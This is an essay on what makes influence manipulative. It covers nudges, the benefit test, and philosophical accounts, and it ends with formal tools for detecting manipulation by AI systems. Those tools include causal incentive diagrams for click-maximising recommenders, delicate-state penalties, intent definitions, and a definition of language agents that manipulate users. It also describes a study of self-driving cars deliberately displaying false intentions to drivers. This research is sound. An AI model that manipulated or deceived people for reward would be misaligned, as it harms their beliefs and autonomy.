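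Government trials avoid much of the publication problem because researchers can obtain the complete record. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison in which nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those in 126 trials by two American nudge units raised it by 1.4 points, which is still clearly above zero.

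Even a default that changes many decisions may do little for the people it affects. Earlier research found that take-up of automatic increases in pension contributions rose from about 25% to about 85% when they were made the default. The KL divergence between those two rates is 1.15 bits, more than twice the figure for any of the traveller's guides. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that, at 21 American pension plans, only 43% of employees actually had an increase on the first scheduled date, and 29% did on the third.

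They also compared employees hired just before and just after nine firms introduced automatic policies. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic increases raised it by 0.2%. Employees without the defaults partly caught up. Many employees with the defaults left before they had earned the employer's full contribution, or cashed out their savings when they changed jobs. A higher savings rate isn't always a benefit, since an employee with expensive debts might do better to pay them off.

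The benefits of organ donation defaults are also less certain than the registration figures suggest. Countries that presume consent have had about six times as many registered donors. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to presumed consent with 18 that did not. Donations from people who had died rose by 7%, which could be due to chance, while donations from living people fell by 29%. In the paper's surveys and experiments, people were less willing to be living donors under presumed consent, partly because they thought it had already provided enough organs.

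These findings weaken the practical case for many nudges. They don't weaken the argument against the benefit test, because that argument needs only one default that works and leaves someone better off. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, adds that the moral objections to nudges don't weaken in proportion to their effects. If a nudge is objectionable because it is hidden, it is just as hidden when it fails. Trying to influence people through irrational processes may also be disrespectful even if the attempt predictably changes nothing and would therefore score zero on both influence and benefit.

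### Honest advice that does harm

The benefit test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose another doctor truthfully tells the patient that her tablets cause serious bleeding in one person in 10,000. Her confidence that they can cause it rises from 50% to 99%. The thought of bleeding frightens her, and her chance of taking the tablets falls from 50% to 10%.

| What the doctor says | Influence | Accuracy gain | Benefit |
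|---|---|---|---|
| A missed dose could kill you (false) | 0.531 bits | −3.31 bits | +0.4 |
| The tablets can cause bleeding (true) | 0.531 bits | +0.99 bits | −0.4 |

A test based on benefit would wrongly classify the lying doctor as helping and the honest doctor as manipulating. Using expected benefit instead of actual benefit corrects the result for the honest doctor only if he couldn't have foreseen the patient's reaction. If he knows that she frightens easily, the expected benefit of telling her is negative. He may still tell her because he thinks she is entitled to know what she is swallowing, and it would be strange to call that manipulation. It would be fair to call it manipulation if he had picked out that fact to frighten her off the tablets, but the figures in the table would be the same in both cases.

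### A car that misreports its plans

A benefit test used as a training reward or a design rule would permit some deception. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) worked out when this would happen for self-driving cars with displays that show other drivers what the car is about to do. They filmed 484 encounters at a junction in Shanghai in which one car turned left across the path of another going straight, and used the recordings to build a game-theoretic model. In the model, a human drives the turning car, while the car going straight is self-driving and can display "I want to proceed first" or "I want to yield", truthfully or not.

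The measure of safety was the time between the first car leaving the point where the paths cross and the second one arriving, with a longer gap being safer. In 40 of the 484 encounters, a false message would have lengthened the gap. In 28 of these, the self-driving car plans to go first but displays that it will yield. The driver was going to let it pass anyway, but because he expects it to slow down, he brakes harder and arrives later. In the other 12, the car plans to yield but displays that it will go first, so the driver speeds up and clears the junction sooner. Among the dangerous encounters, where the gap was under three seconds, the false messages raised the average gap from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the car falsely displayed that it would yield, and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when it falsely displayed that it would go first.

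By the benefit test, the car should deceive the driver in all 40 encounters. These are the encounters where the model predicts that the lie succeeds, but the model predicted drivers' choices correctly only about 83% of the time. A driver who sees "I want to yield" might turn into the path of a car that isn't yielding, and gaining a tenth of a second isn't worth the risk of a collision. This objection is only about the accuracy of the predictions, though. With a better model, the benefit test would justify more deception. Liu and colleagues say that they don't advocate deception.

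### Is beneficial manipulation wrong?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, describes manipulation in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. He objects that it fails to respect their autonomy and that the resulting choices may serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) develops the welfare objection by arguing that manipulators replace the choices of people who usually know their own lives best with the choices of outsiders who know less. This objection is weak in the case of the lying doctor, who probably does know more than his patient about blood pressure, but the autonomy objection is just as strong.

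Sunstein doesn't extend these objections to most nudges, which *Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) treats as an unobjectionable form of influence. One reason, given in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (Sunstein, 2015), is that nudged people keep their freedom of choice and therefore their agency. Another, given in *The Ethics of Nudging* (Sunstein, 2015), is that some arrangement of options is unavoidable. A pension form, for example, must have some default. Objecting to nudging in general is therefore pointless, though a particular nudge may be objectionable.

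The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument from unavoidability with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The example shows that unavoidability isn't a complete defence. It doesn't show that every deliberate default resembles the shove, because an employee can undo a default, while the rival can't get back on the train.

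Critics of defaults also distinguish freedom from autonomy. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes the philosophers Hausman and Welch, who argue that a default leaves people's alternatives virtually unchanged but "pushes" them without rational persuasion, so they have less control over their own evaluations and deliberation. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* takes a middle position, arguing that nudging need not be manipulation. It sorts nudges into four types by how transparent they are and what kind of thinking they act on.

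Cohen (2025) accepts that much beneficial influence is manipulative but denies that this makes it wrong, because he thinks manipulation is often but not inherently bad. He calls it a "lubricant" in social life. For example, he would say that a host who calms a nervous guest by non-rational means, so that the evening goes well, is manipulating the guest. If he is right, a developer shouldn't try to eliminate all manipulation. But she would still need a way to tell the host from the lying doctor, and the benefit score is positive for both.

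Robert Noggle, another philosopher, argues that manipulation works by inducing mistakes and is bad because mistakes are bad. This fits the view that manipulation is always wrong to some extent, though a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. On that view, the doctor's lie might be justified if his patient would otherwise die, but the doctor would still have a reason to look for an honest alternative. Others hold only that manipulation is presumed wrong, and that some situations cancel this presumption completely. A chess player who sets a trap, for instance, has no reason to regret that he couldn't win more openly.

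### Counting lost autonomy as a harm

A defender of the benefit test can reply that the doctor's benefit score leaves out the autonomy the patient lost by being lied to. If that loss counts as 0.5, her total change is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the lie no longer passes the test.

This handles the first version of the case, but it makes the verdict depend on the stakes. If the tablets were worth 10 to her instead of 1, the benefit would be 4 and the total +3.5. The doctor would count as helping rather than manipulating her, although he told the same lie and she formed the same false belief. The total may be a sensible guide to whether he should lie, but it doesn't determine whether he manipulated her.

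Someone also has to choose the 0.5. If it depends on how much the patient minds, the test counts no loss when a doctor lies to a woman brought up never to question doctors. If it is the same for everyone, the test no longer uses only the target's own goals. Either way, the tester must already know that a lie or a guilt trip reduces autonomy and a frank conversation doesn't, which is the distinction the benefit test was supposed to provide.

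Manipulation may even increase autonomy over time. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that improves her critical thinking and opens up new careers. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it reduces autonomy can reply that the teacher reduced hers briefly but increased it overall, which would explain why what he did was slightly wrong but justified on balance. The philosopher Sarah Buss objects more fundamentally that manipulation doesn't usually take away a person's ability to choose, but relies on it. Massimo Renzo agrees that manipulation works through this ability, but thinks this is why it is wrong. Even when the manipulator wants only what the person wants, he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

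### Judging the policy

We could instead ask what would happen if doctors lied whenever they expected a lie to help. Suppose one patient in ten would be in danger if she missed a dose. If doctors warn only those patients, a warned patient can be certain that missing a dose would endanger her. If they warn everybody, a patient who knows this should put the chance that she is at risk at only 10%, and the patients who are at risk lose a warning that could have saved them.

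Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of drawback when they tested 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. Half knew nothing about possible deception. Their average gap was 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 with a truthful one and 3.40 with one that was sometimes false. The researchers told the other half beforehand that the display might be false. These drivers rated their trust in it at about 5 out of 10, compared with about 8 in the first group, and the two cars took longer to get through the junction than with no display. The lower trust didn't make the crossings less safe, though, and with only 12 drivers in each group the results are tentative.

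Judging policies therefore explains why a lie that helps one patient can be a bad practice. It also reveals side effects, such as the fall in living organ donors, that are missed by asking whether one default benefited one person. The welfare objection in *Evaluating Manipulation* is also about policies, since a rule against manipulation may do more good than case-by-case judgment, even if it forbids some beneficial lies.

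But the loss of trust depends on people finding out. In the simulator, the warning lowered trust whether or not the display lied, and drivers who had no warning trusted the lying display almost as much as the truthful one (8.1 against 8.3). A secret policy of beneficial lying would therefore pass the test more easily than an open one, which gives the influencer a reason to hide it. The tester also has to decide which policy an act belongs to, because a narrow policy of lying only to patients who will die otherwise and can never find out may pass even if a broad policy of lying whenever it helps fails.

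### Asking the target

The remaining defence is to ask whether the target would endorse the influence on reflection. The smoker may thank his daughter ten years later, and his approval seems to matter in a way that her own opinion of her methods doesn't. Endorsement is weak evidence when the influence changed the target's goals, as with the cult recruiter's victim, but the smoker already wanted to stop. Many nudges may also steer people towards something they already want. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a nudge's effect depends on whether it favours an option that the person already wanted.

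Staying in a default doesn't necessarily show endorsement. An employee who never opts out of a pension may approve of it or may never have opened the letter, and critics object to defaults precisely because they work on people who do nothing. Asking what she would choose if she were fully informed and perfectly rational doesn't solve this either. Schubert (2015) points out that real people's preferences are incomplete, often inconsistent and dependent on context, so that question may have no settled answer.

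The tester also has to ask the target the right question. The patient may be glad that she took her tablets but furious that her doctor lied to her. Asking only about the result measures benefit again. To ask about the method, the tester has to tell her what the doctor said, what was false in it and why it worked on her. Her answer could then distinguish the lie from a frank conversation with the same result, but only because she now knows how each changed her mind.

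## What do philosophers say makes influence manipulative?

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some look at the target's thinking, and others at the influencer's beliefs, aims or level of care. The same remark can therefore be manipulative on one account but not on another.

Suppose the guide wants the traveller to take the steep road on the left. He tells her, truthfully, that most people her age find it too hard. Her chance of going left rises from 50% to 90%, so his influence score is 0.531 bits. She may go left because she enjoys a hard climb and now knows where to find one, or because the remark stings and she wants to prove him wrong. He may have meant to inform her or to goad her, and she may or may not have noticed what he was doing. Each account of manipulation treats some of these facts as decisive, but we can't infer any of them from the two probabilities.

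### Bypassing or subverting reason

An old and natural idea is that persuasion works through the target's reasoning and manipulation bypasses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary manipulation doesn't work like this. Somebody who gives in to flattery or nagging has still thought about what to do. The idea fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which an unnoticed message makes people buy a drink, but the encyclopedia notes that such techniques are almost certainly much weaker than their reputation.

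Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives a counterexample to the claim that manipulation must bypass reason. Jones, a presidential candidate, needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he is very sceptical that God exists. The voters conclude that he is like them and take this as a reason to vote for him. Jones seems to be manipulating them, but his plan depends on their reasoning, since it would fail with voters who couldn't draw that inference.

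Perhaps Jones subverts their reasoning instead. Subverting could mean causing a state of mind that stops people from thinking properly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. But a manipulator can also use a flaw already present in someone's reasoning. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor doesn't want to give a 90-year-old patient an expensive treatment she is demanding. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her that 10% don't, and she decides against it.

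We could cover the doctor's case by defining subverting as preventing reason from doing its job, whatever the source of the flaw. If that job is to serve the target's own aims, the definition misses a man who hopes to inherit money from his cousin. The man knows that his cousin would see no reason to live if he stopped believing in God, so he shows him the best arguments for atheism. The cousin reasons carefully from his own beliefs and kills himself. We could widen the definition again by saying that reason's job is to guide people towards what they really ought to do.

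Gorin aims his last two cases at this widest definition, because the targets have good reasons throughout. In one, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. He prepares by giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the other, a candidate who is running only to fight global warming finds out which other policies voters like and argues well for those policies, which Gorin stipulates are correct. Gorin thinks both people are manipulators because they choose reasons for their effect, and good reasons are sometimes the most effective.

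The adviser is a debatable example, since one could say he was only preparing to manipulate you. The candidate is a better one, because most of her voters oppose the environmental policies she really cares about. Even so, people who find her manipulative are probably reacting to her motives, which no test of the voters' reasoning would detect.

Manipulation is hard to define as influence that adds something non-rational, such as an emotion, because emotions can fit the facts. A graphic picture of what smoking does may frighten a smoker who already knows the risks, but according to the encyclopedia it is doubtful that this is manipulative. Asking someone to imagine being treated the way he treats others also appeals to feeling, and it is a normal part of moral argument. If we allow that fitting emotions belong to good reasoning, we still have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative,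 which is close to the original question.

To apply any of these accounts to the guide's remark, we would need to know what went on in the traveller's mind, such as whether she weighed the road's difficulty or merely reacted to the slight. For the widest version, we would also need to know which road she had most reason to take.

### Trickery and mistakes

Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), defines manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray by making their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. For example, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. The definition also covers Jones, whose voters end up with a false belief about him.

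The standards that count are the influencer's own, just as lying depends on what the speaker believes to be true. If the guide thinks wounded pride is a foolish reason to climb a hill, he manipulates the traveller by provoking it. If he thinks a traveller ought to feel such pride, the same remark with the same effect isn't manipulative. This view is hard to accept in more serious cases, because it implies that a cult recruiter who sincerely believes people should be terrified of leaving the group isn't manipulating those he terrifies.

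Some philosophers therefore use objective standards. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, thinks Noggle's account leaves unclear how far the influencer must try to see things from the target's position. He argues that the account can't give a plausible answer if it ignores whether the influencer's beliefs about the target are valid.

Gorin objects that a benevolent manipulator may want the target to do exactly what he believes she should do. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives the example of a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat well. He may accept that they choose for a poor reason, but that isn't his aim. Klenk also describes a politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, because their anger will put off undecided voters. The opponents' anger is reasonable,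 so he hasn't led them into an unsuitable emotion, but he has still used them.

Pressure is another difficulty. Klenk imagines a terrible cook called Mark, who tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he made. She may eat it without having any false beliefs or inappropriate feelings.

Noggle's later theory, the Mistake Account, answers some of these objections. His book *Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. Including processes helps with the cafeteria example. A pupil who picks the salad only because it was at eye level bases the choice on a trivial fact, which is a mistake in the process even if the salad was the right choice. To cover pressure, Noggle counts akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, as a mistake. A parent who believes that her son shouldn't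 have a phone, but buys him one to stop his nagging, makes this mistake.

Manipulative pressure probably does not always work this way. The parent may reasonably decide that some peace is worth buying a phone, and Mark's wife may reasonably decide that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband. Noggle could reply that the parent has just made a bargain with her son. That reply is much less convincing in the case of Mark's wife, because what Mark does to her seems manipulative whether or not she is right to give in. The encyclopedia treats the claim about akrasia as unsettled and cites Cohen's 2025 book as challenging it.

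To apply the 1996 definition to the guide, we would need evidence of what he thinks the traveller ought to believe and feel. The Mistake Account would instead require evidence that she made a mistake, so we would need a standard of correct reasoning to compare hers with. Going left 90% of the time doesn't show that she is making a mistake, because she may have thought it through.

### Pressure that falls short of coercion

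Other philosophers start from cases like Mark's. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King give an example, quoted in the encyclopedia, of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. They place this pressure between persuasion and coercion because she finds it awkward, but not overwhelmingly difficult, to refuse. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are similar, since each makes refusing somewhat unpleasant.

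Iago manipulates Othello without putting any pressure on him, so not all manipulation is pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way of manipulating people. Even that may be too broad, because some pressure doesn't seem manipulative. The encyclopedia mentions someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the other person has made it clear that she doesn't want them. He is pressuring her, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. Joel Rudinow's 1978 account would exclude him, because it counts pressure as manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a weakness that he believes will leave the target unable to resist. By that standard, the doctor manipulates his patient if he is relying on her being too timid to refuse.

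An observer would therefore need to know what penalty the influencer attached to refusing and what weakness he thought the target had. As with threats and offers, the observer can't learn either from the target's chance of complying.

People also use "manipulation" for changes to someone's situation that don't affect how she thinks. Rudinow describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to be suicidal. A police officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man deceives the officer but only uses the rules against the psychiatrist, whose reasoning is faultless. Noggle prefers the term "maneuvering" for leaving another person with very few options.

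### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The paper contrasts manipulation with persuasion and coercion, which are usually open. The definition explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them. It also explains the worry about online companies, which can use personal data to find out who is in debt or feeling insecure and choose when to approach them.

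By this account, the cafeteria manager's arrangement is plausibly manipulative, because it is meant to work without the pupils noticing. A nutrition label isn't, because it encourages people to stop and think. Greenspan discusses another example, from Mark Twain's *Tom Sawyer*, in which Tom pretends to enjoy a tedious chore and his friends become eager to do it. They come to value the job by picking up his feigned enthusiasm, not by treating his opinion as a reason, so they would probably struggle to explain what changed their minds.

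Open guilt trips are the main problem for this account. If a man tells his sister that he intends to make her feel guilty every day until she visits their grandmother, she knows what he wants and how he means to get it, but many people would still call it manipulation. Teenagers who nag for a phone don't hide anything either. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, adds that the target of open emotional manipulation sometimes actively cooperates. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) cites a study of website design whose title quotes a user feeling "definitely manipulated" even when aware of it.

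Susser and colleagues suspect that such people are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. They say that, strictly speaking, an attempt to manipulate succeeds only if the target is unaware of it, because once she knows about an influence she can take it into account like any other. This explanation fits a clumsy flatterer but not the brother, who announces his plan. His sister may understand it perfectly and still be unable to shake off the guilt, so understanding an influence doesn't always stop it from working.

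Another suggestion is that a manipulator must hide his intention, even if the influence itself is obvious. Iago hides his, but friends who pressure a boy to smoke usually make their aim clear.

To apply Susser and colleagues' account, we would need to know what the traveller noticed at the time, how easily she could have noticed more, and whether the guide tried to conceal what he was doing. Even proof of concealment wouldn't show that she had lost her autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous, so loss of autonomy would need a separate test.

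### Carelessness about reasons

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator doesn't care whether his method helps the target see what reasons she has. Klenk compares this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Someone can influence a person without caring about her welfare and still not manipulate her. For example, he might put up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine but have no interest in the people who read it.

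The main test is whether the influencer would have chosen another method if this one hadn't revealed reasons to the target. The guide passes if he would have kept quiet had his remark only stung the traveller and told her nothing useful about the road. If he would have made the remark anyway because it works, he is manipulating her. A politician who gives excellent arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it also fails the test if she would have used bad arguments had those won more votes.

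Klenk says that coercers, unlike manipulators, rely on reasons, because a threat works only if it gives the target a good reason to comply. By this standard, the bully with the dog is not a manipulator. But Mark doesn't seem to be one either, even though Klenk presents him as a clear case, since his wife eats the lunch because he has given her a reason to.

Klenk's formal definition has a further, more troublesome condition, under which an influencer also manipulates if the method he chooses wouldn't in fact reveal reasons. A guide who has confused the two bridges would then be a manipulator, even though he took every care to show the traveller what she had reason to do. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) avoids this with simpler wording. Influence towards a goal is manipulative if the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain why the influencer chose his method. That purpose does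 explain the mistaken guide's choice, so he isn't manipulating her.

The account may still cover too much. A job applicant wears a good suit because suits impress people, not because one day's clothing reveals much about how he will work. The encyclopedia says it is odd to call this manipulation. Klenk accepts that lovers and the parents of small children often manipulate one another harmlessly, and says context determines whether manipulation is wrong. He could say the same about the suit, but "manipulation" would then include much that nobody would complain about.

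Klenk's test and the influence score both use counterfactuals, but about different people. We compute the score by varying what the guide does and recording how the traveller responds. To apply Klenk's test, we would have to vary what the guide's method reveals to the traveller and record whether the guide still chooses it. Measuring the traveller's responses, however precisely, doesn't tell us how the guide chooses his remarks. Klenk thinks researchers could study such choices with causal models.

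### Lists of features

A definition could cover both Iago's trickery and the pressure of nagging by joining the two with "or". Rudinow's final definition does this, counting an attempt to influence someone as manipulative if it uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness. Such disjunctive definitions cover more cases than either half alone, but they don't explain why we use one word for both. The Cardiff essay adds a practical objection to long lists. A designer who tries to avoid both hidden influence and harm may find that being more open makes some harm more likely, and she can't tell from the list which matters more.

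Requiring both deception and pressure works less well. Greenspan suggests that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion, and many real manipulators use both. But a group can manipulate someone through pressure without telling her anything false, and a misleading hint can be manipulative without any pressure.

Cohen thinks no definition of manipulation will work. According to the encyclopedia, his 2025 book describes manipulation as operating a person like a mechanism and lists features that make this metaphor apt, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects the target doesn't want. No feature is necessary, but an act is closer to a clear case of manipulation the more of these features it has and the more strongly it has them. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, quote a comparison with geologists, who can study mountains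 without an exact rule for where a hill becomes a mountain.

They also raise a doubt that affects every account here. Philosophers test definitions against their own intuitions about cases, and those intuitions may reflect the outlook of educated people in rich Western countries. Nearly all the counterexamples above rest on such intuitions. Different groups would probably agree about Jones, but they could easily disagree about the man who leaves before telling his lie.

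Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation is often less important than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. This is sensible advice for a developer, who could check for false beliefs, concealment and pressure separately without deciding which of them amounts to manipulation. She would need different evidence for each, and to produce a single manipulation score she would also have to decide how much each one counts.

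### Can something without intentions manipulate?

Many definitions of manipulation mention the influencer's intentions, which makes them hard to apply to software. The Cardiff essay describes automated website tests, in which a program randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and keeps whichever brings in more traffic. The program may keep a page that exploits visitors' weaknesses, even though the designer only wanted a "good" website and nobody chose the exploitative version.

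Even people may manipulate others without fully intending to. Marcia Baron points out that it sounds strange to apologise for manipulating someone and add that one didn't mean to. She concludes that a manipulator must be aiming to get the other person to do something, but that he may be unaware of this aim and need only be reckless about his method. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems to be their purpose, although Joan doesn't consciously intend it.

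Philosophers have given several answers to whether software can manipulate people. If manipulation requires an intention, the website program doesn't manipulate anyone, though a person could use it to do so. Some who keep this requirement for the clearest cases allow that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or say that its influence is "manipulation-like". Klenk's account applies more directly, since the program selects pages for their effect, regardless of whether they reveal reasons. One can also trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it, which has the advantage of identifying somebody to hold responsible.

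Accounts that define manipulation only by the influence itself avoid the dispute. The political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as influence that the target doesn't know about or understand, which could come from a person or a program. Noggle's 2025 definition, as worded, also mentions only a mistake in the target's mind, whereas his 1996 definition required an attempt to cause one. But an account with no condition on the influencer is too broad. The honest guide who has confused the bridges causes a mistake in the traveller's beliefs, and hardly anybody would call that manipulation.

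For a program, the missing condition could be the reason the influence persists. Skyrms replaced intention with benefit to the sender so that his definition of deception would cover fireflies, and a similar substitution works here. The website program keeps a misleading page because misleading people brings in traffic, whereas the mistaken guide would change his directions as soon as he learned the truth. To show that the program keeps the page for this reason, one would have to examine what it selects for and whether it would have kept the page if visitors had understood it. Click counts wouldn't be enough, because a clear page and a misleading one can attract the same number of clicks.

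## Can a condition on the target's reasoning be measured?

Researchers can measure parts of such a condition, but each method relies on a model of the people or programs involved, and that model can be wrong.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al.) sorts existing definitions of manipulation along the axes of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward during training. It has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour affects some objective. Influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Under the counterfactual definition of harm, influence is harmful if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

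They don't combine the axes into a final definition, because each one causes problems. An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, since a system may never learn the manipulative behaviour its reward favours, and an untrained system could manipulate somebody by chance. A definition without intent covers a system that happens to do something covert and harmful while trying actions at random. If the definition includes harm, somebody has to decide which changes to a person's beliefs are harmful, and people will often disagree about that for political reasons.

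### Incentives in a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect, and it marks an agent's decision and the reward that the agent maximises. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a program that recommends posts and earns a reward when the user clicks. Two paths lead from its decision to its reward:

posts shown → clicks

posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

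An agent has what they call an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable affects the agent's reward. They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. The second path above runs through the user's opinions, so the program may gain by changing them. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

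To measure how much this path contributes, we vary the opinions and keep the posts the same. Suppose the user clicks on 50% of calm posts, and on 60% of inflammatory posts once they have made her angry. If she instead had the opinions that calm posts would have left her with, she would click on only 45% of the same inflammatory posts. The program therefore gets more clicks from inflammatory posts only because they change her opinions, which adds 15 percentage points.

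Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the example, that model would predict 45% for inflammatory posts and 50% for calm ones, so the program would show calm ones. This works only if the predictions exclude the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. One way to ensure this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

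A diagram can't distinguish a manipulative recommender from a good tutor. A program that chooses maths exercises to raise a pupil's test score also has a path through the pupil's beliefs, and so an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the program would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Like an influence score, the path doesn't show whether the influence helps or harms the target. The diagram also doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and it may leave out part of the target's mind. If inflammatory posts get more clicks by making the user lonely, a designer who checks only for paths through the user's opinions will miss the incentive.

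### Protecting part of the target's mind

A designer could instead let a system influence people freely except through certain mental states. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Farquhar and colleagues. The designer lists the beliefs, moods and other states that the system should have no incentive to change, and specifies how they would vary naturally. Together these states are called the "delicate state". The system then gets no reward for effects that pass through the delicate state, or is penalized for them, but is still rewarded for its other effects.

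We can split an influence score in the same way. The guide's remark about the steep road and people the traveller's age gives her a fact and also hurts her pride. Suppose the fact alone, with her pride at its usual level, would raise her chance of going left to 60%, not 90%. The score would then be 0.029 bits instead of 0.531, so nearly all of the guide's influence depends on her hurt pride.

Nobody can observe that 60% directly, because the remark has both effects at once. A researcher could estimate it by putting the same fact on a signpost and counting how many similar travellers go left. But the sign might also sting, or travellers might trust it more than they trust the guide.

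Who is penalised depends on which of the traveller's states we protect. If we protect all her beliefs, the honest guide and the liar get the same penalty, since both change her route by changing what she believes about the bridges. If we protect only her pride, neither is penalised. To penalise only the liar, we would have to protect the accuracy of the traveller's beliefs, which requires knowing the facts.

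Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. If the user clicked on only 40% of calm posts, the recommender would still show her inflammatory ones because she clicks on 45% of those, and they would still make her angry. The natural state is also hard to specify. Carroll and colleagues note that "no recommender" could mean random posts, the newest posts first or a competitor's service, and that people's views might become more polarised without any recommender.

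### What the influencer intends

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent using an agent's own probabilities and preferences. An agent intends an act if it performs the act, has at least one alternative, and expects no alternative to turn out better.

Roughly, to test whether an agent intended an effect, we imagine that the effect will happen whatever the agent does. If some other act would then be at least as good for the agent, the effect was part of its reason for acting. The formal definition uses the smallest set of effects for which this holds, which leaves out by-products. The intended outcome is the one the agent likes best among those it thinks possible. So a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient survived, but didn't intend the death.

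Whether the innkeeper on the east road intends the traveller to hold a false belief depends on the choice of variables. Suppose he knows that the east bridge is gone but tells her it is standing so that she will pass his inn. He could have kept quiet if she were going to believe this anyway, so he intends her to believe it. If a single variable represents "falsely believes that the bridge is standing", he intends her false belief. If one variable represents what she believes and another represents whether it is false, he intends the belief but not its falsity, because only the belief brings her past the inn.

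Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a case where someone diverts a runaway trolley towards a man whose body will stop it before it kills five others. The person who diverts the trolley intends only the collision if the model separates it from the man's death, but intends his death if the model doesn't separate them.

The result also depends on which alternatives we consider. In another of their examples, a man chooses a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend over one that pays the same and would please his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job.

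Language models pose a further problem, because nobody has a list of a model's probabilities and preferences, including what it expects a listener to do. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking at behaviour instead. We could change how a system's acts affect people and see whether it adapts in a way that maintains its influence. This could provide evidence of planning, but an honest guide would also pass, since he will draw the traveller a map if she doesn't understand his directions.

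### Benefit to the agent and a fault in the response

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, leave intent out. By their definition, a language agent's message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the agent, and does so for at least one of these reasons:

- the message bypassed her rational deliberation;
- she adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unsuitable emotion;
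- she is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost if she doesn't do what it says.

Benefit here can mean a higher reward under the agent's training objective. Requiring a benefit rules out mistakes, as in Skyrms's definition of deception. But the objective alone may not be enough to identify manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a language model that picks up manipulative habits from its training data by imitating text from the internet.

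Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is broad. It can cover a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief, or graphic pictures of what smoking does. They accept this because they want to know about such influence even when it is harmless. The definition also covers the bully with the dog, so it doesn't separate manipulating from coercing.

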